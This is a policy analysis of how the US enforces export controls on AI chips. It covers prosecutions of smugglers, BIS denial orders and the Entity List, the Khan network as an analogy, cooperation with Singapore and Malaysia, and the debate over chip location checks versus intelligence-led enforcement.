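Prosecution is slow even when it works. Greg Lui, a Californian whose company was Earthmade Computer, allegedly sent servers to China without licences in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) puts their value at more than $300 million. Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, about two years after the last of the alleged exports.

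Cases against people abroad can take much longer. US prosecutors charged a Bulgarian, Milan Dimitrov, in 2020 over sensitive chips for Russia, and Greece extradited Dimitrov in August 2024. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that Dimitrov was sentenced to time served after 38 months in custody. Two other defendants are still fugitives.

### Cutting off companies and their money

BIS can act against a company without a trial. A temporary denial order bars the company from any dealings in goods under US export rules, usually for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. A senior official can sign one without first hearing from the company if needed to prevent an imminent violation. BIS can also send sellers an "is informed" letter to notify them that they need a licence to supply a particular buyer. A letter is fast and can stay private, so it may stop a sale without alerting the whole network.

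A committee of several departments needs reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted, or might act, against US security or foreign policy before putting it on the Entity List. In one chip case, a Beijing company had financed a front company in California. BIS listed the Beijing company in 2014, but the engineer who controlled the front company was not sentenced until 2021, when the Department of Justice announced a prison term of more than five years.

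Listing is much faster than a trial, but it works best on companies that can't easily change their names, such as a cloud company with buildings, staff and customers. The owner of a listed shell company can start another in days, and BIS then has to discover the link between them. Location reports might draw attention to the new company sooner, but they wouldn't reveal its owner.

Financial sanctions reach further because they affect banks. The Treasury can freeze a person's or company's assets under US control and forbid Americans to deal with them. Foreign banks often drop the customer too, because they don't want to lose access to dollars. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president impose these sanctions after declaring an emergency. Executive Order 13382 of 2005 uses that power against suppliers of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes, but it would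 be hard to apply to a reseller that supplies chips to a Chinese cloud company. A similar order for AI chip diversion would be one way to do what CSIS suggests.

Banks can also notice a network before anyone else has identified it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, they generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction to the Treasury's financial intelligence office. Hao Global's payments were obvious candidates for a report, because a small company that passes on foreign money almost at once looks like an agent for somebody else. Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. But US institutions file millions of these reports a year, so one about Hao Global might have received no attention without a tip about chips.

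### What sellers have to know

US export rules require sellers to look into warning signs and forbid them to make a sale they know will lead to a violation, but don't require them to trace every chip to its final user. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but Grunewald and Fist say it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A Senate subcommittee's staff recommended in 2024 that BIS treat a failure to investigate serious warning signs as a knowing violation.

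A billing address is weak evidence of diversion, because companies commonly and lawfully centralise their invoices in one country and have the goods shipped to another. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, 18 per cent of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but goods shipped there made up less than 2 per cent of revenue (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices.

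Lenovo asked Hsu who would use the chips, and Hsu first named an American user and later an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo says the buyer falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests Lenovo took part in the scheme. Grunewald told The Wire China that a company like Lenovo should still face questions about whether it could have checked more carefully. Tracing Hao Global's ownership would have led only to Hsu, a Texan. Lenovo would have learned more by asking where the money came from and confirming the order directly with the Thai company.

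Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS require a notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. The requirement would help in court as well as in investigations. A prosecutor might struggle to prove that a reseller in Penang knew its customer was sending servers to China, but could more easily prove that the reseller never reported the sale. They also propose *qui tam* lawsuits, which let a private person sue a violator on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

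In January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring foundries to find out whose chips they were manufacturing, after chips that TSMC had made for a company called Sophgo turned out to be Huawei's. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that in August 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, wrote to demand enforcement.

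In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for illegal shipments worth $126 million. This was the maximum, since BIS can generally fine a company up to twice the value of a sale. If a company makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales, a fine of twice their value makes the sales unprofitable on average when the chance of paying it is above 20 per cent. A shell company with no assets can ignore the fine, so heavy civil penalties mainly deter the established companies that sell to shells.

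### The Khan network

The best-known success in counterproliferation is the break-up of Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear supply network. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and led Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

The network worked much like a chip diversion network. Its brokers bought parts and machine tools from workshops in several countries, hid the real customers and moved goods through Dubai. A company in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts and later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

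According to the British government's Butler review of 2004, British intelligence had evidence by 2000 that the network was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. The British and American governments delayed closing the network to identify more of its suppliers and customers, and Libya kept receiving equipment in the meantime.

In 2003 the agencies followed a shipment of the Malaysian parts to Dubai, where workers loaded it onto a German-owned cargo ship, the *BBC China*, bound for Libya. At the request of the American and German governments, the owner ordered the ship to the Italian port of Taranto. In early October officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Because the owner cooperated and Italian authorities could search the ship in port, nobody had to board it by force at sea. The officials missed one container, which reached Libya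 the following March.

Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the US about its weapons programmes that March, before the seizure, so this was not its only reason for giving them up. But the seizure gave the two governments physical proof of a programme that Libya had not fully admitted. Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December 2003 and handed over equipment and documents that exposed more of the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Malaysian police detained the network's main organiser in Dubai, B.S.A. Tahir, that May.

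Intelligence, a seizure and pressure on governments had already broken the network, and the courts contributed much less. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan, and Malaysia released Tahir in 2008 without a trial. The US imposed sanctions on Khan and a dozen associates only in January 2009. The Swiss government destroyed sensitive files in the case of three engineers, at least one of whom had reportedly worked with the CIA. The three avoided further prison time under a 2012 plea deal.

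### How far the comparison holds

More than three years passed between good intelligence about the Libyan sales and the interception of the *BBC China*. That was soon enough because Libya still needed thousands of working centrifuges and many more years to make a bomb, so seizing parts late could still prevent it. An AI chip, by contrast, is useful as soon as someone installs it. If its computing power loses 30 per cent of its value each year, the buyer gets about half of its total value in the first two years. It took roughly that long to arrest Lui in California, and such an arrest doesn't stop anyone in China from using chips already installed there.

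Chip smuggling is also easier to hide in lawful trade than nuclear smuggling, because thousands of companies want AI servers but very few buyers have a good reason to want centrifuge rotors. Ordinary chips are even harder to control. Gerut cites a Ukrainian government analysis that found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them from the US, despite years of controls. Many of these components are cheap and widely used in civilian products.

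AI chips are somewhere between rotors and ordinary chips. They cost about $30,000 each, so a large order involves a lot of money, and running the chips takes a lot of electricity. Khan could commission parts from any workshop with the right machines, but only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips, so BIS can require customer checks and, perhaps, location checks on nearly all of the supply. Location checks would use signed reports from the chips themselves, which was not possible with aluminium tubes. Renewable licences could help even more when investigations are slow, because officials could disable chips after a network had delivered them.

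Partner governments were essential against Khan, and they would be against chip networks too, since most servers never enter the United States. The larger difference is that Libya's leaders decided to give up their nuclear programme, which ended their demand, while China's government wants its companies to have computing power. Breaking up one chip network therefore leaves demand for another to meet.

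### What the chip cases have achieved

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five chip prosecutions by 1 December 2026. Shao brings the total to at least 15. Sun, Hsu and Hao Global have pleaded guilty, but a court excluded key evidence in one of the cases. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, is due in court in May 2027, two years after the best-documented shipments in his case.

*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison, far below the maximum, for conspiring to export AI chips. One case is weak evidence of what later defendants will get, especially in much larger cases, but a sentence this short may not deter a broker who can make millions from one order. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were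 more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget.

The biggest announced seizure came from Operation Gatekeeper. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all of that were chips at $30,000 each, it would be about 1,700 chips, or 0.6 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. In the Florida case, 400 A100s reached China before law enforcement stopped attempts to export 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. The Justice Department is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

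Seizures understate what enforcement achieves because they leave out the deals that arrested smugglers would have made later. Fines can make enforcement look more effective than it is. Gerut reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May 2026 for semiconductor technology sent illegally to China. Over four fifths of that came from Applied Materials ($252 million) and Cadence ($95 million), in cases about manufacturing equipment and design software. Those cases may have made chip sellers more careful, but they didn't break up any AI chip networks.

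### Whether disruption has reduced smuggling

No public evidence shows that these cases have reduced the total number of chips reaching China. Epoch AI's median estimate of that number rose by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025. The rise does not show whether enforcement worked, because the ranges for the two years overlap heavily and most of the large prosecutions came later. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026.

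Smugglers appear to adapt. The New York warehouses replaced the Atlanta route within months. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). This may be a response to stricter checks abroad or an older practice that reporters have only now noticed. Some of the deals may be legal.

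Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips needed for the most advanced AI, but could supply research institutes or military users that run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. If Heim is right, breaking up the largest networks could slow China's leading AI companies without doing much to stop a military laboratory that needs 500 chips.

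Black-market prices would be a better test of enforcement than the number of arrests. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the US and arrived within weeks, which suggests that enforcement was not yet making them scarce. Suppose dealers in Shenzhen charged 10 per cent above the US price before a major arrest and 40 per cent above it six months later. If demand had not changed, supply had probably fallen. Researchers would need to track the price of Blackwell chips, because licensed sales of H200s could lower the price of smuggled H200s even if the arrests had reduced smuggling.

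## Getting other governments to act

Suppose BIS learns that 500 smuggled servers are in a warehouse in Johor, in southern Malaysia. US export rules still apply to the servers, but a BIS agent can't force the door, seize the records or arrest the owner. Only Malaysian officials can do that. Most of the servers in the known cases passed through places where American officers also lack these powers.

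The agent would need Malaysian customs data to learn whether the servers had already left, company records to learn who owns the buyer, and local officials to get inspectors into the building and make any arrests. What the smugglers did must also be a crime in Malaysia, because most governments will search a building or extradite a suspect for another country only if the conduct would be a crime at home too. This condition, called dual criminality, is hard to meet because breaking an American export rule is seldom a crime in other countries.

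Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in reply to a parliamentary question that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). The government expects companies to take other countries' controls into account, but its police won't arrest anyone just for breaking them.

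### What each form of cooperation requires

The US can post an export control officer to an embassy if the host government agrees. The officer can ask to see a buyer's servers, but the buyer can refuse unless local officials come along with powers of their own. For example, BIS visited Megaspeed in Singapore on 24 June 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the visit as a voluntary check in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that BIS agents made it "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". Both descriptions may be right. Singapore's police interviewed Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, on the same day and took her passport, which BIS had no power to do.

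Both governments need legal permission to share data. Customs services usually exchange shipping records under a mutual assistance agreement that limits how the recipient can use them. Each government's own law must also allow it to pass on companies' confidential information. American law keeps export licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS therefore can't simply publish a list of chip buyers, though it could more easily justify giving one to a foreign customs service in confidence.

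In a joint investigation, police forces can exchange tips informally. Evidence for a trial usually needs a formal request for legal assistance, in which one government asks another to search a building, question a witness or get bank records. An answer can take months, and the conduct under investigation often has to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). Governments can also set up a standing arrangement. The Singapore Police Force (2026) signed a memorandum of understanding with the FBI in July, which it announced alongside its work against scam syndicates. A similar arrangement for chips would at least establish which officials each government should contact.

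Matching controls are the hardest form of cooperation to arrange, because the host country has to adopt or change its own rules. They are also the most useful: once moving a chip without a permit breaks local law, local police can act without an American request, and dual criminality is no longer an obstacle.

### Which governments can control chips

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, written in early 2025, compared American export powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It found that all six could restrict advanced chips but none had all the American powers.

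| Power | How it helps against diversion | Who had it in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Requires a permit for every listed chip that leaves the country | All of them, though in the EU the member states decide |
| End-user list | Restricts sales to named companies | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, in limited forms. EU members would have to use sanctions |
| End-use rule | Restricts unlisted goods meant for a forbidden purpose | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
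| Services control | Stops citizens from helping with a forbidden project | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Control of foreign-made goods | Lets the government restrict resales in other countries | None had a real equivalent to the American rule |

Most allies built their export control systems on international agreements against weapons proliferation. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan avoided this delay by using their own laws to restrict chipmaking equipment. But several months passed between the announcement and the first enforcement, and Chinese companies used that time to stock up. China's imports of this equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023.

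The legal powers that partner governments lack matter less for AI chips than for chipmaking equipment. The US already claims authority over nearly every advanced AI chip, wherever it is made, so a partner doesn't need authority beyond its own borders. It mainly needs to require permits for chips leaving the country, which gives its customs officers a reason to hold a shipment.

CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement capacity, as well as legal authority, help explain why allies have done less than the US. Later events support this. When CSIS wrote, no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of companies to which exports require a permit. Malaysia, which the study didn't cover, introduced its own permit requirement for AI chips a month later.

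### Singapore's unanswered requests

Singapore has no special law for AI chips, so it prosecutes suspected smugglers for fraud. *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025) describes the first case. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Police suspected the buyers of lying about the final destination, which would be fraud by false representation, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

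Breaking US export rules isn't a crime in Singapore. Prosecutors there can use a fraud law instead, but the case then depends on what somebody said in Singapore. If a company declares that its servers are going to Malaysia, and a different company later ships them to China, the first company may not have lied. Prosecutors also have to prove where the servers went. Shanmugam said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked both the US and Malaysia for information.

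Singapore says it got little help from the US. Its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, after an anonymous tip. The US had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but the ministry says Singapore learned of this only on the day of the BIS visit in June 2025. For about four months, the two governments investigated the same company separately, even though Shanmugam had publicly asked the US for help in March.

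In July 2025 Singaporean officials asked the US to help them get information from Super Micro, whose cooperation had been limited. They repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. By November 2026 they had still received "limited information or assistance". The police had decided in February that they didn't have enough evidence that Huang Le had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

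The joint American statement, issued four days after Singapore's, does not answer the complaint. US prosecutors may have had good reasons to hold back, since they were preparing the Super Micro case and grand jury secrecy limits what they can share. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for what they do or don't provide, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). She and the US deputy secretary of state have since agreed to stay in contact. Even so, if the US had the records that Singapore needed, it lost a possible prosecution by withholding them.

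Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, a substantial effort for a small country. It began this effort without an American request, which suggests that the US does not always have to push its partners to act.

### Malaysia's permits and missing records

Since July 2025, anyone sending American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit, and the rule has led to seizures. On 15 October 2026, customs officers found 30 AI servers worth 49.5 million ringgit (about US$12 million) in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another and were listed in the paperwork as electronic components.

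Customs officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind at least five cases, in which they seized goods worth more than 100 million ringgit in total (roughly $24 million). That is about half as much as American authorities seized in Operation Gatekeeper. The seizures still covered only a small number of chips, perhaps a few hundred, and customs announced no convictions.

The permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the country doesn't require a licence to import the chips, and that data centres don't have to tell the government who their end users are. A smuggler who avoids customs on the way out may therefore leave no official record of having had the chips. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked the US for a list of importers, and told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia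 could not enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026).

Malaysia could collect these names itself by requiring an import permit. But an American list would be quicker, and Nvidia and the server makers already hold much of the information.

The three governments also disagree about what they have asked one another. On 10 November Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the trade ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether its chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that neither Singapore nor the US had made a formal request. Yet Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for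 information, and BIS had inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in 2024. Perhaps the earlier requests were informal, or concerned other companies. Either way, Malaysia says it received no formal request about a company that Singapore had been investigating for 21 months. C4ADS describes smugglers exploiting this kind of gap between jurisdictions.

Malaysia also has a lot to lose from stricter enforcement. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The government wants both American chips and Chinese customers, which was possible until recently.

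### Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates

Taiwan can stop diversion earlier than any other partner because most advanced chips and many servers originate there. Its law requires permits for strategic goods, and CSIS considers Taiwan a partial exception among allies, which otherwise have no China-wide controls on advanced chips. Taiwan's economy also depends on American customers and protection, so its interests are closer to Washington's than Malaysia's are. The detention of two Super Micro employees and an Albatron executive shows that Taiwanese prosecutors will act against people in well-known companies, though detention is only an early step. Taiwan has also barred Huang Le from entry (Stan, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal*).

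The United Arab Emirates has cooperated mainly by making promises about its own companies. Advanced chips have needed a US licence to go there since 2023, so Washington can offer licences in return. In May 2025 the UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion, as part of a deal for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, provided it met security and reporting requirements. This approach suits a country with a few large buyers that the government can control. It would be much harder to copy in Malaysia, which has 117 approved data-centre projects.

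### The licence requirement for five countries

The November 2026 BIS rule, which also covers remote access, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS imposed the requirement without asking for public comments beforehand, but is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says the rule gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive without a licence.

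The requirement applies to sales within each country as well as to imports. If a distributor in Penang sells 100 servers to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, that sale needs a licence too. Because each legal resale in these countries should now leave a record with BIS, the rule does much of what Grunewald and Fist's proposed notices would do.

A seller needs no licence if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but must report the transaction. Google can therefore keep equipping its own data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to review an application. BIS has some reason to treat them differently, because it can demand records from Google and take it to court. But an American headquarters is weak evidence of an honest buyer, since Hao Global, the shell company in Operation Gatekeeper, was in Texas. A smuggler might now set up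 an American parent company to avoid the licence, and BIS would have to notice this from the sellers' reports.

The licence applications and the reports on American buyers should give BIS much of the list that Malaysia wants, at least for new shipments. BIS could pass the names to Malaysian customs, which could then compare them with export permits and look for chips that have arrived but are no longer where they should be.

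Malaysia first asked Washington to clarify the rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported on 18 November that the government would notify the 117 projects once it had official word of the requirements. Five days later, the US added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist. By 1 December, Malaysia had told all 117 projects not to host those companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them.

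Anwar also said Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but would not stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His statement seems to concern wider trade talks, because the BIS rule deals with American chips coming into Malaysia. On 6 December he called the restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control, and asked two ministers to assess their effects (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

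Singapore's response was milder. Teo said the government was talking to affected businesses and wanted to help legitimate ones keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised to continue the Megaspeed investigation.

### Does pressure bring cooperation?

Malaysia's behaviour suggests that American pressure can get other governments to act. The Malaysian government introduced export permits in 2025 after such pressure, and its customs service has used them to make seizures. It then told its data centres to avoid Megaspeed within about a week of the United States blacklisting the company. Three weeks earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said there was no credible evidence against Megaspeed's local arm.

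An older case also supports this view. In early 2007 the US proposed stricter licensing for a new group of countries with a high risk of diversion, and the UAE, whose ports the Khan network had used, was an obvious candidate. The UAE passed an export control law that August and reportedly shut down about 40 companies soon afterwards. The US never put the proposal into effect.

But the UAE could avoid the penalty by acting first, whereas the five countries faced a rule already in force. BIS had a reason not to wait, since a long warning would have let buyers stock up, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese controls. However, acting without a long warning hurts honest companies immediately. Even before BIS announced the rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said that if the US began to investigate a company, "no lender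 will touch you". Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year.

A government that loses investment may still help the US because it fears worse restrictions, but it may do only what Washington can see. Telling 117 projects to avoid seven named companies is easy and public, while finding the next front company takes months of police work, and success would give the US more evidence that the country is a smuggling hub. Singapore has particular reason to feel badly treated, since it investigated on its own initiative, asked for American help, and was then put on the same list as countries that had done less.

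American policy on China makes it harder to persuade other governments to act. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's position "inconsistent and mercurial" and says partners need a stable one to follow. A Malaysian official could fairly ask why local customs should spend money keeping H200s out of China when BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of them for Chinese customers.

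The rule has been in force for only three weeks, which is too short to show whether serious investigations will follow. So far, pressure seems to produce new rules and public instructions, but the Singapore case shows that a willing partner can still fail because it lacks information from the United States. BIS could make action more likely by telling each country what it must do to get off the list. The American equipment controls of December 2024 set a precedent by allowing South Korea to gain an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls. For Malaysia, the conditions might be keeping an import register and promptly answering requests about particular shipments.

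### What chip checks could do without a host

A location check needs much less help from the host government. A landmark server in Singapore can challenge a chip in Johor without a Malaysian warrant, and the chip maker can see whether the chip replies. If 500 chips stop responding, BIS can find out even if Malaysian customs has no record of their arrival. BIS can then refuse the buyer's next licence or tell American suppliers to stop selling to the buyer, also without Malaysia's help.

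If the buyer refuses to explain what happened to the 500 chips, only Malaysian officials can search the building or arrest the person who moved them. Location checks therefore reduce the need for partner governments' help in finding suspicious buyers, but not in gathering evidence or punishing anyone. They might increase the demand for local help, because each unexplained failure to respond could lead to another request for a visit.

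The checks could make requests to other governments easier to answer. An intelligence agency may not want to tell Malaysia how it knows about a front company, but sharing a list of serial numbers for chips that have stopped responding wouldn't expose an informant. Malaysian customs could look for those numbers at the airport. Singapore's police could have used such a list to ask Malaysia about particular servers, though the list wouldn't have proved that Huang Le knew a declaration was false.

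Supporters of location checks also argue that the checks would let Washington approve more sales to these countries. Suppose BIS will accept losing 1,000 chips a year to diversion in Malaysia. If buyers there divert 10 per cent of the chips they receive, BIS can approve 10,000 a year. If checks cut that share to 2 per cent, it can approve 50,000 for the same expected loss.

The argument is sound for smuggling, but nothing yet obliges BIS to approve more sales when the risk falls. The UAE got its chips through promises between governments and companies, so its case doesn't show that verified chips would get the same treatment. In Malaysia, much of the American concern is about remote Chinese customers, whom location checks can't detect, so BIS would still have to look at who uses a data centre before approving a larger order.

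BIS could try the idea on a small scale while it reviews the first applications from the five countries. It could decide faster on applications from data centres that run location checks and name their customers, and publish how long those decisions take compared with the rest. This would give a Malaysian company with mostly local customers a good reason to accept the checks, and its government a good reason to help BIS follow up when one of the company's competitors failed them.

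## Dividing money and staff between the two approaches

An investigator who spends a month visiting data centres can't spend the same month tracing the owners of front companies. Congress similarly has to decide whether to pay for more investigators, require a way to verify where chips are, or do both.

### The case for intelligence

The argument in CSIS's critique of the Chip Security Act has five premises:

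1. Front companies and resellers carry out diversion, and restricted companies can also rent chips abroad without moving any.
2. A chip's location reveals little about who is using it.
3. Location checks are unreliable, because smugglers can fake a location and honest data centres keep some chips offline or switched off.
4. A legal requirement would burden chip makers, give hackers a new way in and push foreign customers towards other suppliers.
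5. BIS has too few people and tools to follow chips through the supply chain.

CSIS concludes that hardware mandates can't replace intelligence-driven enforcement, and that the government should build up BIS's ability to track end use, break up networks and work with allies. It is open to location checks, but wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to review whether they are feasible before anyone requires them. It would also give companies that voluntarily verify their end users easier access to chips.

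The first, second and fifth premises are well supported. The third is only half right. VPNs and added delay don't defeat a landmark check that the owner has to pass, but CSIS is right that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may not have been smuggled.

For the fourth, CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because the US could control them through their software. Cost and a wish for independence also influenced those countries, so the example is weak evidence of how a cloud company would react to a location check. CSIS also warns that major design changes to a chip take two to three years. That delay matters only if the checks need new hardware, and the June 2026 version of the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require any.

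Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that BIS needs intelligence, not that location checks are a bad purchase.

### The case for mandates

Supporters of the Act also base their argument on BIS's shortage of staff. As AI Frontiers presents it, location checks would help the agency decide where to send its few investigators.

Intelligence agencies learn about a buyer if they choose to watch that buyer or if somebody comes forward. A location check covers every buyer whose chips have the software, including buyers nobody suspects, and extending the check to one more chip costs almost nothing.

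The checks could also help expose networks. IAPS suggests regulators would probably monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper, rather than single chips. If chips from six unconnected buyers stopped responding and the same shipping company had carried all of them, investigators would have good reason to look at the shipper.

Supporters want a legal requirement because smugglers won't comply voluntarily, and a seller that asks awkward questions may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says current enforcement is insufficient and cites $2.5 billion "made from smuggled chip sales". That figure overstates the allegations in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors specified only $510 million of servers reaching China, but even the smaller sum supports the foundation's point.

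Jacob Feldgoise of CSET makes a more modest case for location checks. He told Tavenner that they would give BIS leads and force smugglers to spend money getting round them. He said the extra cost could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much. Even with these benefits, enforcement would still require investigators.

### Three different claims

People who oppose mandates often treat three claims as one, though the evidence for each is quite different. The claims are that chip checks can't replace intelligence, that they add little to it, and that they draw effort away from it.

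Most supporters of chip checks already accept that the checks can't replace intelligence. According to AI Frontiers, BIS may struggle to stop smugglers without more staff, even with good location checks. Avellar and Grunewald write that their proposed methods detect violations, which BIS would still have to investigate and punish. A later IAPS outline of a landmark system doesn't cover restricted companies that rent chips in permitted countries. CSIS's slogan is therefore correct, but it isn't an argument against using both chip checks and intelligence.

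The claim that checks add little is more open to dispute. Tech Policy Press argued in 2025 that a chip's location means little without context. But investigators usually have some context, as Super Micro's compliance staff did when they held shipments to Company-1.

Intelligence works better in other cases. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the C4ADS study of public records, mapped the ownership of Megaspeed, which no location check could have done. But the study's records of purchases and shipments account for only about 500 chips, so public records are a poor way to find most of the missing ones.

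Avellar and Grunewald's ratings also suggest that methods aimed at the buyer are not enough on their own. They rated three of their six ways to check a chip's location as highly effective. None of their four ways to check users and uses got more than a medium rating, and comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business got a low one. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and don't cover secret intelligence.

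Checks on the chip will add less if restricted companies rent chips instead of smuggling them. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that renting through the cloud was already "a path of least resistance". BIS has since restricted these rentals, but a landmark still can't detect them.

There is very little evidence that checks draw effort away from intelligence. O'Bagy, who works on AI policy at the technology trade group TechNet, wants Congress to give BIS more money, expertise and intelligence instead of new mandates. O'Bagy warns that new rules could "divert resources" from more valuable enforcement, but is referring to bills on remote access. O'Bagy objects to the Chip Security Act mainly on grounds of cost, privacy, security and competitiveness.

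Nvidia is expanding both kinds of work. According to Martin, it announced a new team for national security and global intelligence alongside its location requirement for foreign neoclouds. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the vice president in charge of this work will answer directly to Jensen Huang. But Nvidia can easily afford both, and it made these promises three days before Huang testified to the Senate. BIS has far less money, and its investigators could lose a lot of time to false alarms.

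### What each approach costs

CSIS estimates that a firmware update for location checks would cost under $1 million. It estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server.

The firmware figure probably comes from IAPS. Transformer also attributes an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware to researchers there. But the 2024 IAPS paper gives under $1 million as the likely cost of building a software system and running it for several years, which appears to include the landmark servers. If so, CSIS's estimate for the servers alone is several times higher than IAPS's estimate for the whole system.

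The origin of the $25,000 figure is unclear, and it seems high for a machine that mostly sends short messages. Renting 100 basic cloud servers at $100 a month each would cost $120,000 a year. A landmark would cost more than a basic server because somebody has to confirm its position, protect it from hackers and keep its measurements calibrated.

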